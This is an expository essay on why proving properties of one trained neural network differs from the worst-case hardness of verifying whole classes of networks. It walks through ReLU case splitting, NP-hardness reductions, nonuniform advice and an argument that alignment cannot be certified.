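# Why verifying one trained model differs from verifying a class of models

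## Verifiers, worst cases and advice: the ideas needed

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about a network's outputs on every input in some region, whereas ordinary testing samples only a few. For this purpose, a neural network is a long arithmetic formula containing many numbers, called weights, which training has set. A verifier is a program that takes the weights and a property and returns "holds" or "fails", though some may also return "don't know".

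A well-known hardness theorem says that, assuming P ≠ NP (roughly, that some puzzles are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check), no efficient verifier is right about every network and every property. The theorem covers an infinite collection of networks, whereas an auditor, say someone at a regulator who must decide whether a model is fit for release, has one file of weights and a short list of properties. It isn't obvious whether the theorem matters to the auditor, even though the file belongs to the collection. To answer that, we need some vocabulary from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, and a small network to use as an example.

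### ReLU networks and case splitting

Much of the research concerns networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A unit computes a weighted sum z of the numbers it receives and outputs max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. The rest of the network is linear, so once we fix which units are active, the whole network becomes a single linear formula. Fast algorithms can find the largest value of such a formula over a box of inputs.

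*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a network with one input, x, and two hidden units as its running example. The hidden units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output y is their sum. (The paper describes the output as identical to the input, which is right on the interval it checks, from 0 to 1. For negative x the output is −x, so y is the absolute value of x.) Suppose the property is that y is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1. The inputs x = 0.3 and x = −0.7 both satisfy it, but testing them leaves infinitely many inputs untested. Splitting each unit into its two cases covers all of them.

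| First unit | Second unit | Inputs in this case | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x from 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| inactive | active | x from −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| active | active | x = 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 only | 0 | 0 |

The property holds. If the limit were 0.5 instead of 1, the first row would break it, and x = 0.8 would be a counterexample.

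Two units gave four cases, and each further unit doubles the count, so k units can give up to 2ᵏ. Katz and colleagues tested their method on networks with 300 ReLUs each, which can give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases, far too many for any computer to check one by one.

Only undecided units count towards k, however, and a little arithmetic often decides a unit for free. In the example, anyone who has assumed x > 0 already knows that the second unit is inactive, so two cases would have done the work of four. Over the interval from 0 to 1 the network needs no splitting at all. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the output −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). They ask whether the output can fall to −0.5 or below. If the first unit is inactive then x₁ is at most 0, so x₁ − x₂ is at most 0 as well, the second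 unit is inactive too, and the output is 0. Half the search is over after one split. (The answer lies in the other half: the input (0.3, 0.7) gives −0.6.)

Verifiers do this systematically, using a method called branch and bound. They compute bounds on the sum entering each unit, mark as decided every unit whose bounds lie on one side of zero, split on an undecided unit, and compute the bounds again. With k undecided units, the resulting tree has at most 2ᵏ leaves and may have far fewer. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the others. In a network of 300 units, that means 30 splits and up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, cases, which is a large but not unreasonable number. The order of splitting also matters. Swisa and Katz trained a program to choose the next unit and cut average verification time by between 5.88% and 56.20%, depending on the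 setting and the rule they compared it with.

2ᵏ is the number of steps one method takes in the worst case, and another method might take fewer. The history of 3-SAT, a better-studied problem, is a warning against assuming that no faster method exists. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a logical formula of a certain simple form. Many hardness results rested on the hypothesis that solving it takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in a post on his blog Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm is faster than the hypothesis allowed, but its exponent is of order n log log n / √(log n), which grows almost as fast as n, so it is still not efficient. It also solves formulas, not networks.

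### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can only check a property that someone has written down exactly. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) writes properties in the form "for any input x that meets condition A, the network produces an output that meets condition B". For example, if a network labels a photograph "dog", a typical property is that it gives the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from the photograph's by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Nobody can state in this form what it is to recognise dogs in general. Albarghouthi and others think that choosing the properties is harder than verifying them.

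A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" for a property that fails, and complete if it returns "holds" for every property that does hold. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines both terms the same way. Neither soundness nor completeness alone makes a verifier useful, because a program that always prints "don't know" is sound and one that always prints "holds" is complete.

Fast verifiers are commonly sound but incomplete. In the two-unit network, for example, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A verifier that keeps only these two ranges and adds them concludes that y lies between 0 and 2. This proves that y never exceeds 2, but not that y never exceeds 1, because the sum of the ranges allows both units to be at 1 together, which no input causes. The verifier therefore has to return "don't know" about a property that holds. *FAME* (2026) attributes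 "don't know" answers in general to loose bounds like this one. Splitting once on the sign of x fixes the problem here, but a large network may need a very large number of splits. The hardness theorem applies only to verifiers that are sound, complete and efficient, so it doesn't rule out verifiers that lack one of these properties.

### P, NP and coNP

Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n of its input, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is not efficient. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an efficient algorithm. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives an example from Facebook: are there 300 users who are all friends with one another?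 Given 300 names, a computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find the names that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP.

The class coNP is defined like NP, except that every "no" has a short proof instead of every "yes". Whether verification is in NP or coNP depends on how the question is phrased. "Does some input in the region break the property?" is in NP, because a bad input proves the "yes" and checking it means running the network once. "Does the property hold on the whole region?" is the same question with the answers swapped, so it is in coNP. Testing individual inputs can show that a model is unsafe by finding one bad input, but it can't show that the model is safe, even after a million good ones.

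The rules of verifier competitions have to account for this asymmetry. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring system that gives 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for a wrong one, and gives nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. The organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand. When two tools disagree, the one that reported a violation must supply an input that produces it, and the organisers check the claim by running the network on that input. There is no comparable test for "holds". If one tool returns "holds" on an instance that no other tool can settle, and nobody has a counterexample, the answer may be right or may come from a bug. *SoundnessBench* is a set of test problems designed to address this gap in existing collections.

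A claim of safety can still have a short proof for a particular model. The four-row table above is such a proof, and a reader can check it without repeating the search that led to it. This kind of proof is called a certificate, which is extra information about one model that lets a verifier quickly check that a property holds. Most theorists expect that NP and coNP differ. If they do, no single system of certificates provides short ones for every network that satisfies its property, though it may provide them for many.

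P versus NP is still open. In his December 2026 post, Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He adds that software could solve the instances people care about even if P ≠ NP.

### Worst case and average case

That possibility exists because P ≠ NP is a statement about worst cases. A problem is hard in the worst case if no efficient algorithm is correct on every instance of it. If verification is hard in this sense, then any efficient verifier that always answers "holds" or "fails" is wrong on some network. It must be wrong on infinitely many, since a programmer could patch a finite number of errors with a lookup table. A different verifier may go wrong on different networks. The theorem doesn't identify a single network on which every efficient verifier is wrong, and it couldn't, because if the property holds for a given network, a program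 that prints "holds" for every input is both fast and correct on that network. Nobody should trust such a program, but explaining exactly why is a large part of the auditor's difficulty.

Average-case hardness is a stronger condition than worst-case hardness. It requires every efficient algorithm to fail on a substantial share of the instances drawn from a stated distribution. Whether a problem meets this condition can depend on the distribution. In factoring, for example, finding a factor of a randomly chosen large number is often trivial, because half of all whole numbers are even. But if the number is the product of two random thousand-digit primes, no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them in reasonable time.

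Training draws networks from a distribution, since the same recipe run with a different random start yields different weights. Nobody has a usable mathematical description of that distribution. We therefore can't tell from a worst-case theorem whether the networks companies train are easy cases, like even numbers when the task is to find a factor, or hard ones, like products of large primes.

### Uniform algorithms, circuits and advice

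Nearly every program in daily use is uniform: one algorithm handles inputs of every size. The same sorting routine sorts ten names or ten million. A circuit, by contrast, has a fixed arrangement of gates and a fixed number of input wires, so solving a problem for inputs of every size takes a family of circuits, C₁ for inputs of one bit, C₂ for two bits and so on. The family has polynomial size if Cₙ has at most nᶜ gates for some constant c. Every problem in P has such a family. Some problems outside P have one too, because the definition doesn't require C₅₈ to be related to C₅₇. If an efficient procedure can print Cₙ given n, the family is uniform and the problem is in P. Dropping that requirement gives a larger class, P/poly, whose circuit families may be nonuniform.

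The same class has a second description, which is often easier to think with. An ordinary efficient algorithm receives, along with its input of length n, an extra string of polynomial length called advice. The advice may depend on n but not on the input itself, so one string has to serve all inputs of that length. Nobody counts the cost of finding it. (The descriptions match because the advice can spell out the circuit Cₙ, and a circuit can have the advice wired into it.)

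Testing whether a number is prime is a good small example. The Miller–Rabin test takes an odd number N and a second number, the base, and does a quick calculation that may show N is composite. It never identifies a prime as composite, and for any odd composite N, at least three quarters of the possible bases reveal that N is composite. Programs normally pick bases at random and accept a tiny chance of error. Advice removes that chance for numbers of up to 32 bits, because the bases 2, 7 and 61 together detect every odd composite among these roughly four billion numbers.

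Short lists of this kind exist at every length, by a counting argument. A given composite slips past n random bases with probability at most about 4⁻ⁿ. There are fewer than 2ⁿ composites of n bits, so the chance that any of them slips past is below about 2⁻ⁿ, and almost every list of n bases must work for all of them. Proving that a particular list works may still be very expensive. (Primality has had an efficient algorithm without advice or randomness since 2002, so here the advice is only a convenience.)

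The advice does not have to be computable, so P/poly contains some problems that no algorithm can solve. For example, one bit of advice for each n can record whether the nth computer program ever halts. But the advice cannot list the answers for every input, since there are 2ⁿ inputs of length n and the advice string has only polynomial length.

Unlike this kind of advice, a certificate concerns a single network, and the verifier checks all of it. A sound verifier does not return "holds" when given a faulty certificate, whereas the definition of P/poly assumes that the advice is correct.

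### Nonuniform models and nonuniform verifiers

*AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (Computational Complexity, October 2025) explains how machine learning changed Fortnow's mind about nonuniformity, which had long been seen as a technicality, including by him. Training is long and happens in advance, and the resulting weights act as a nonuniform circuit. Training a larger model produces a new circuit with new weights. Fortnow uses TC⁰ as a rough model of neural networks. It contains the problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits with a constant number of layers, whose gates fire when enough of their inputs are on. Theorists know very little about the limits of such circuits when the family may be nonuniform, and cannot even rule out that they solve every problem in NEXP, a class that allows exponential time for checking a solution. A reader objected that newer models keep adding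 layers, and Fortnow granted that asymptotic definitions are hard to match with real systems.

Fortnow develops the idea further in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026). A frontier model has about a trillion weights and reads up to about a million tokens (fragments of words) at once. A trillion is a million squared, so the number of weights is polynomial in the length of the input, as advice should be. The weights take months to produce and seconds or minutes to use. Fortnow also notes that the learning process is typically uniform, and that talk of uniformity needs care at a single fixed length. That caution is deserved because, strictly speaking, "nonuniform" describes a family of circuits, and one trained network is one circuit. The comparison to advice is a good account of where a model's abilities come from, but it isn't a theorem about any particular model.

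Whether a model is nonuniform is a separate question from whether its verifier may be. The verifier treats the model as data. Its input is a file containing the weights and the property, and n is the length of that file. The program of Katz and colleagues is a uniform algorithm, and it accepts the weights of a trained network just as it accepts weights typed in by hand.

So the hardness theorem still applies when the model is a nonuniform circuit, because it limits uniform verifiers and places no condition on where the network came from. We also can't assume that months of training have already supplied the verifier's advice. Training makes the model good at its own task, such as predicting text, and weights can be excellent for that task without helping to prove anything about all inputs.

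Advice for a verifier, in the sense of P/poly, would be a string fixed before the auditor's file arrives. It could depend only on the file's length, and it would have to work for every network of that length, including networks that nobody will ever train.

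## What has been proved about the hardness of verifying neural networks

Katz and colleagues published the hardness theorem in 2017, in the same paper as their verifier. It concerns a problem that later authors call reachability. Given a ReLU network N, a list of linear inequalities on its input and another on its output, the problem is to decide whether some input x satisfies the first list while N(x) satisfies the second. If the second list describes bad outputs, the auditor's property holds exactly when no such input exists.

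Reachability has been proved NP-complete. So if P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm fails to give the right answer for some network and property. Which network it is may depend on the algorithm.

### The 2017 proof and its repair

Katz and colleagues' proof of NP-completeness has two parts, membership in NP and NP-hardness, and they made a mistake in each. Sälzer and Lange pointed out and repaired both mistakes in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), and gave fuller proofs in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). They saw no reason to doubt the theorem.

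To show that the problem is in NP, one needs a short, efficiently checkable proof that a bad input exists whenever there is one. The bad input itself is the obvious candidate, but it is a list of real numbers, and Katz and colleagues gave no bound on their digits. If the only bad inputs had coordinates with exponentially many digits, no efficient algorithm could even read them. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which units are active, which takes one bit per unit. Given such a list, an efficient algorithm for linear programming can find a bad input with that pattern or establish that there isn't one. A standard result about linear programs guarantees a solution of polynomial length whenever a solution exists, so if there are bad inputs, at least one is short.

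The mistake in the other half concerns the translation of 3-SAT formulas into networks. In 3-SAT every variable is true or false, whereas a network's input can be 0.5. Katz and colleagues therefore attached to each input a small network computing ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), for some small ε. They claimed that, for x between 0 and 1, the result lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or of 1. With ε = 0.1, however, the input 0.5 gives ReLU(−0.4) + ReLU(−0.4) = 0, which passes the test. In fact every x between 0 and 1 passes. The replacement is ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals |x − ½| − ½ and is zero only at 0 and 1. (Katz and colleagues also fixed this half themselves, slightly differently, in a longer version of their paper.)

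Sälzer and Lange then showed that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, they build a network with one input per variable and 2n + m hidden units. For each input x, two units add |x − ½| to the output. This term is at most ½ and equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1. When all inputs are 0 or 1, one unit per clause subtracts a positive amount if the clause is false and nothing if it is true. The output can therefore equal n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true, which is possible exactly when the formula has a solution.

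Reachability is NP-hard even for eight-layer networks whose weights and biases all come from the set {−c, 0, d}, where c and d are any positive rational numbers. For example, the values can be −1, 0 and 1. Another version of the result limits every unit to two inputs with nonzero weights.

Sälzer and Lange remark that practical applications easily meet these requirements, and they think it unlikely that anyone will find a useful class of networks that can be verified efficiently. Their remark is fair with regard to a network's shape, but these are worst-case results. The fact that a trained network belongs to a class for which verification is NP-hard is not evidence that this particular network is hard to verify.

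### A formula turned into a network

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, July 2026) gives a reduction from 3-SAT that is simple enough to follow by hand. Each clause of the formula becomes four ReLUs, and the network's largest output determines the maximum number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy.

A clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The network has one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal's value ℓ is x for the variable and 1 − x for its negation. Three of each clause's four units compute ReLU(ℓ − ½), one for each literal, and each enters the output with weight 2/3. The fourth computes ReLU(L − ⅓), where L is the mean of the three literal values, and enters the output with weight −1. Without the fourth unit, a clause with three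 true literals would add three times as much to the output as a clause with one, although both clauses are true.

For the clause (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) the numbers are as follows.

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Literal units, weighted | Fourth unit, weighted | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

The clause is false at (0, 0, 0) and scores 0. It is true at (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) and scores exactly 1/3 at each. The input in the last row corresponds to no assignment and scores lower than either.

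A reduction needs this last fact to hold for every fractional input, since otherwise the network could reach a high output at a point that says nothing about the formula. Let D be the total distance of the clause's three inputs from the nearer of 0 and 1. Because ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the three weighted literal units add up to L − D/3. Subtracting the fourth unit leaves

clause output = min(L, ⅓) − D/3.

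Now round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with ½ going to 1. If the rounded assignment makes the clause true, the formula above still gives at most ⅓. If it makes the clause false, each literal value equals that input's distance from its rounded value, so L = D/3 and the output is at most 0. At the rounded point itself, a true clause gives exactly ⅓ and a false one exactly 0. Rounding therefore never lowers the output of any clause, and the maximum always occurs at a genuine assignment. Adding up m clauses gives Soltanalian's identity:

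largest output over the box = (m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

A small change can make a safe network unsafe, as two networks in Soltanalian's experiments show. Each has 32 ReLUs and encodes eight clauses. In the first, the clauses contain x₁, x₂ and x₃ with every combination of negations. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the largest output is 7/3. The second network replaces (x₁ or x₂ or x₃), the clause that is false at (0, 0, 0), with a second copy of one of the others. The assignment (0, 0, 0) then satisfies every clause, and the largest output is 8/3. The property "the output never exceeds 2.5" therefore holds for the first network but not the second.

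Given any formula with m clauses, a computer can quickly construct the corresponding network because it has only 4m units. A verifier then checks the property "the output never exceeds m/3 − 1/6". If some assignment satisfies the formula, the output reaches m/3 and the property fails. If none does, the output is at most (m − 1)/3 and the property holds. A sound, complete and efficient verifier would therefore decide every 3-SAT formula efficiently, and P would equal NP.

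Soltanalian checked the identity on 18 random formulas, whose networks had between 72 and 188 ReLUs. An independent optimiser's results matched the identity to within 10⁻¹⁴. The identity also shows that even approximating the largest output is hard. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be completely satisfied from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The largest output of the corresponding network is m/3 in the first case and at most nine tenths of that in the second, and no efficient algorithm can always distinguish the two cases unless P = NP. Soltanalian uses this wide gap to show that small random changes to the weights don't make the problem easy in general.

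### Few inputs and many layers

These networks have one input for every variable in the formula, so a long formula needs many inputs. For networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, however, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) proved in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that verification takes time polynomial in the number of units.

With two inputs, each unit switches between active and inactive along a straight line. N lines cut a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions, and the network is linear inside each one. So 300 units create at most 45,151 regions, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive units. An algorithm can list the regions and solve a linear program in each. With ten inputs, the same 300 units can produce about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ regions, and with 300 or more inputs the bound is 2³⁰⁰ again. The running time therefore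 depends on the number of units raised to a power that grows with the number of inputs, d.

Under a standard assumption, no verification algorithm can keep d out of the exponent of N, even for networks with one hidden layer. Froese, Grillo and colleagues showed this in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), settling a question that was still open that year. Theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm whose running time is some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the input length, and the paper shows that verification is not. Such an algorithm could take time exponential in d and still be much faster than one that takes Nᵈ steps. For ten inputs and 300 units, 2ᵈ × N³ is about 3 × 10¹⁰ steps, whereas N¹⁰ is about 6 × 10²⁴.

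The proof starts from clique, the problem of finding k people who are all friends with one another, and builds a network whose number of inputs is proportional to k. Earlier reductions let the number of inputs grow freely, so they left the question open. The result assumes that clique is not itself fixed-parameter tractable. Theorists write this assumption as FPT ≠ W[1], where W[1] is a class in which clique is one of the hardest problems. It is analogous to P ≠ NP. Each additional layer moves verification to a higher, presumably harder class in the same series as W[1].

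Froese and colleagues also prove that verification is NP-hard for networks with a single input variable if the number of layers may grow. Low dimension alone therefore does not guarantee that a deep network is easy to verify. This limits how much verification can benefit from the structure of data such as photographs and text, which have many input variables but which researchers often suppose lie close to a surface of low dimension.

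### Robustness, and problems above NP

The standard property in the field is that the network gives the same label to every input close to a given one, as in the example of the dog photograph. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that this special case is no easier to verify than a property such as "the output never exceeds 2.5". For ReLU classifiers, deciding whether a nearby input with another label exists is NP-complete, and certifying that none exists is coNP-complete.

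Marro and Lombardi also studied the designer's problem of deciding whether a given network layout has weights that make the classifier robust at a given input. The question has the form "there exist weights such that for all nearby inputs the label stays the same", with one quantifier inside another. They proved it complete for a class called Σ₂ᴾ, which most theorists expect to be strictly larger than NP. If it is, the designer's problem would have no efficient algorithm even on a computer that solved NP problems instantly. They offer this as one explanation for why researchers often soon break published defences against manipulated inputs. An auditor already has the weights, so only the "for all nearby inputs" quantifier remains, and the problem is in coNP.

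### Networks that run in a loop

The networks discussed so far run only once, but many systems apply the same network repeatedly. A controller, for example, may read the state of a machine, adjust it and read it again. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied the simplest version, in which a network with at most four units per layer takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four more, which become its next input. They asked whether any starting point in a given region ever leads to a bad region.

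The problem's hardness depends on whether the number of steps is limited and how the limit is written. If a limit of T steps is written as T tally marks, the problem is NP-complete. If T is written in binary, where thirty digits are enough for a billion, the problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers correctly in every case. For a single pass through a network four units wide, the opposite question, whether every output is safe, is coNP-complete.

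These results hold because a narrow network run in a loop can simulate any computer program. Bournez and colleagues store the program's memory, a string of bits, as the digits of one number in base 4, writing 1 for a zero bit and 3 for a one bit. The string 10 becomes 0.31 in base 4, or 13/16. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap between numbers that start differently, and a ReLU network, whose output can't jump, can change from one response to the other within that gap. Ordinary binary wouldn't work because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, so two different memories would be stored identically.

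Encodings of this kind had been known since the 1990s, but a verifier has to check a whole box of starting points, and almost no point in the box is a valid encoding. The new construction uses the fourth number as a flag. It starts at zero, rises if the network ever reads a digit other than 1 or 3, and never comes down. The bad region includes only points whose flag is still zero, so an invalid starting point can't produce a false alarm.

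The undecidability result depends on exact arithmetic. Each shift of the simulated memory multiplies a number by four, so any error also grows fourfold. On a real computer with a fixed number of digits, the four numbers can take only finitely many values, so the loop must eventually repeat itself, and an algorithm with enough time could follow every path to its end. Bournez and colleagues suspect that networks that never magnify differences between inputs don't reach the two harder levels, but haven't proved it.

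These theorems don't cover transformers, the networks behind current language models. Bournez and colleagues extend NP-completeness to smooth units such as GELU, at a width of six and with a small tolerance in the answer, but they list as an open problem attention, the operation that combines information from different words. Some hardness still carries over by a simpler argument. A transformer alternates attention with ordinary feedforward layers, and if the attention weights are set to zero, only the feedforward layers transform the input. If those are ReLU layers and the inputs are real vectors, the class of transformers contains close copies of the hard networks above. This argument doesn't account for the rescaling step that most transformers apply between layers, and it doesn't cover questions about actual text, where the inputs are discrete.

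### Rice's theorem and its scope

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is an older and more general undecidability result that some writers on AI safety cite as a barrier. It applies to any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind.

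Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints a forbidden word. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w, discards the output, and then prints the forbidden word. The new program prints the word exactly when M halts on w, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so no such checker can exist.

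Rice's theorem covers programs in a general-purpose language with unlimited memory. A feedforward ReLU network isn't such a program. It always finishes, and an algorithm can settle any reachability question about it by checking the 2ᵏ activation patterns of its k units, so the problem is decidable. The same is true of a language model with a fixed limit on input length. With 100,000 possible tokens and room for a million of them, it has roughly 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Nobody could run them all, but decidability only requires that the number be finite. Rice's theorem becomes relevant when a model works in a loop with external storage that can grow without limit, because the combined system can then be as general as any computer. Even then, the theorem rules out only a single checker for all such systems.

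### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness doesn't distinguish a problem that needs 2ⁿ steps from one that needs 2 to the power √n. For sharper statements, theorists used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about the time needed to solve 3-SAT. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic published its own refutation the same week. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity reports that simpler proofs followed within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) described a further simplification a month later.

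P versus NP is still open, so the NP-hardness of verification stands. The refutation of ETH affects only the running-time bounds derived from it. Among the results above, these are the bounds of Froese and colleagues, whose latest version appeared in September 2026, a few weeks before the refutation. They had concluded that, for a fixed number of layers, any verifier needs time of about N to a power proportional to d, which would make listing all the regions one by one close to the best possible method. Their argument used the clique problem, which is to find k mutual friends among n people. According to Computational Complexity, ETH implied that this takes time n to a power proportional to k. A much faster verifier would have solved the clique problem faster than that, contradicting ETH. Because ETH is false, the argument no longer establishes the bounds.

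The result that verification isn't fixed-parameter tractable assumes FPT ≠ W[1], which the refutation of ETH doesn't disprove. But ETH implies that assumption and was one of the better reasons for believing it, so the assumption now has to be justified without ETH.

| Result | Unproved assumption behind "no efficient verifier" | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Sälzer and Lange: one hidden layer, or three weight values | P ≠ NP | none |
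| Marro and Lombardi: robustness at one input | P ≠ NP | none |
| Soltanalian: weights with random noise | some NP problems defeat efficient randomised algorithms | none |
| Froese and colleagues: not fixed-parameter tractable | FPT ≠ W[1] | still stands, with less reason to believe the assumption |
| Froese and colleagues: time N to a power proportional to d | ETH | no longer supported |
| Bournez and colleagues: loops with a binary step limit | none | none |
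| Bournez and colleagues: loops with no step limit | none | none |

The two results on loops do not depend on any unproved assumption, and they would hold even if P = NP. Researchers proved in the 1960s that some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved in polynomial time, and NEXP includes all of those problems.

None of this has made verifiers faster. Removing the support for a bound doesn't show that the bound is false, and a 3-SAT algorithm only helps with networks after a translation that adds variables, which may cancel the gain. There is also no gain at any realistic size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate that its algorithm is just an exhaustive search until the formula reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

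### No single network

With one partial exception, none of these theorems identifies a particular network that is hard to verify. Each proof translates formulas, groups of friends or computer programs into networks and shows that verifying the whole collection of networks is as hard as solving the original collection of problems. Individual networks may still be trivial to verify. Anyone can check the two 32-unit networks by trying the eight corners of the box. A formula with a million clauses gives a network with four million units, and perhaps nobody today can tell whether its property holds. But the theorem doesn't rule out that somebody will find a satisfying assignment or a short proof that none exists. The proofs also don't try to use typical networks. Marro and Lombardi write that they choose the networks a reduction needs without considering how likely these are to arise in practice.

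The exception is a network that runs in a loop. Bournez and colleagues note that their construction, applied to a universal machine (a program that can run any other program), yields one fixed network that simulates every program on every input. Therefore, no algorithm can take any given starting point and decide whether this network ever reaches the region that stands for "halted". The difficulty comes from there being infinitely many starting points.

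Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that even a single network can have a property that cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, if those axioms are consistent. The network's starting point encodes a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms and halts if it finds one. The network reaches a specified region only if the program halts. If the axioms are consistent, it never reaches that region, but no proof from those axioms can establish this. The example requires a purpose-built network, exact arithmetic and an unlimited number of steps.

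By the definitions of complexity theory, every individual feedforward ReLU network, which runs only once on each input, is easy to verify. Sälzer and Lange observe that reachability takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. Any single network has a fixed number of ReLUs, k, so solving one linear program for each of the 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs answers any reachability question about it, in time polynomial in the length of the question. This is true even of a network with a billion ReLUs, because the definitions treat 2ᵏ as a constant, though it would be a number about 300 million digits long.

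## Whether those theorems rule out certifying a particular model: two opposed views

People who accept these theorems disagree about what they imply for a single model. Some researchers conclude that nobody can certify an advanced AI system as safe, even in principle. Others reply that the theorems are about every possible program, whereas an engineer needs a proof about one.

### Soundness, completeness and speed

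Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no one could know with the certainty of a mathematical proof that an AI system is aligned, meaning roughly that it behaves as people intend. The claim applies to any definition of alignment that covers an open-ended range of inputs. Agarwal grants that someone can already define alignment with a function that scores every model between 0 and 1. A model counts as aligned if its score is within a stated tolerance of 1. A verifier takes the model and outputs "aligned" or "unaligned". According to Agarwal's trilemma, no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means running in time polynomial in the size of the model.

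A verifier can have any two of the three properties: soundness, completeness and speed. Exact solvers like the one Katz and colleagues built are sound and complete, but may take exponential time. Verifiers that only compute bounds are sound and fast, but leave some safe models uncertified. A program that always answers "aligned" is complete and fast, but unsound because it also certifies dangerous models. Agarwal thinks that today's safety evaluations give up soundness too, since they score a model on a finite set of prompts or against a proxy for what people want. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content, but that figure applies to OpenAI's own test prompts and doesn't limit what GPT-4 does with others. Agarwal's criticism of the evaluations is fair whether or not the trilemma is true.

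The trilemma rests on two theorems, which Agarwal calls the semantic barrier and the statistical barrier. The semantic barrier is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be fast. For feedforward networks this follows from the NP-hardness of verification, and for architectures that can simulate any computer it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that language models with a fixed input length and finite precision are not in the second group, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

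The statistical barrier is that a sound and fast verifier cannot be complete, because it only has time to test finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with a model that has one input x, between 0 and 1, and one parameter θ. The model outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It is aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. A model with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only when x lies between those two values. If the verifier tests no input in that gap, the models behave identically on every input it tests, so it has to give both the same verdict. Certifying both would be unsound because the second is misaligned, and rejecting both would be incomplete because the first is aligned. Agarwal argues that this barrier would remain even if P = NP.

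### What the two barriers assume

Agarwal introduces the semantic barrier by saying the verifier must decide the property "for every system simultaneously". The theorem depends on this requirement, because for a single model, a program that prints a fixed verdict can be both fast and correct. Such a program doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know the right verdict, but it shows that the theorem answers a different question from Agarwal's initial one, which is about "an AI system".

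The statistical barrier has a different problem. Under Agarwal's own definition, the verifier receives the model, including its parameters, but the proof assumes that the verifier learns about the model only by running it. In the threshold example, a verifier that has the file can judge every model in the family correctly by reading θ and comparing it with 0.05, without trying any inputs.

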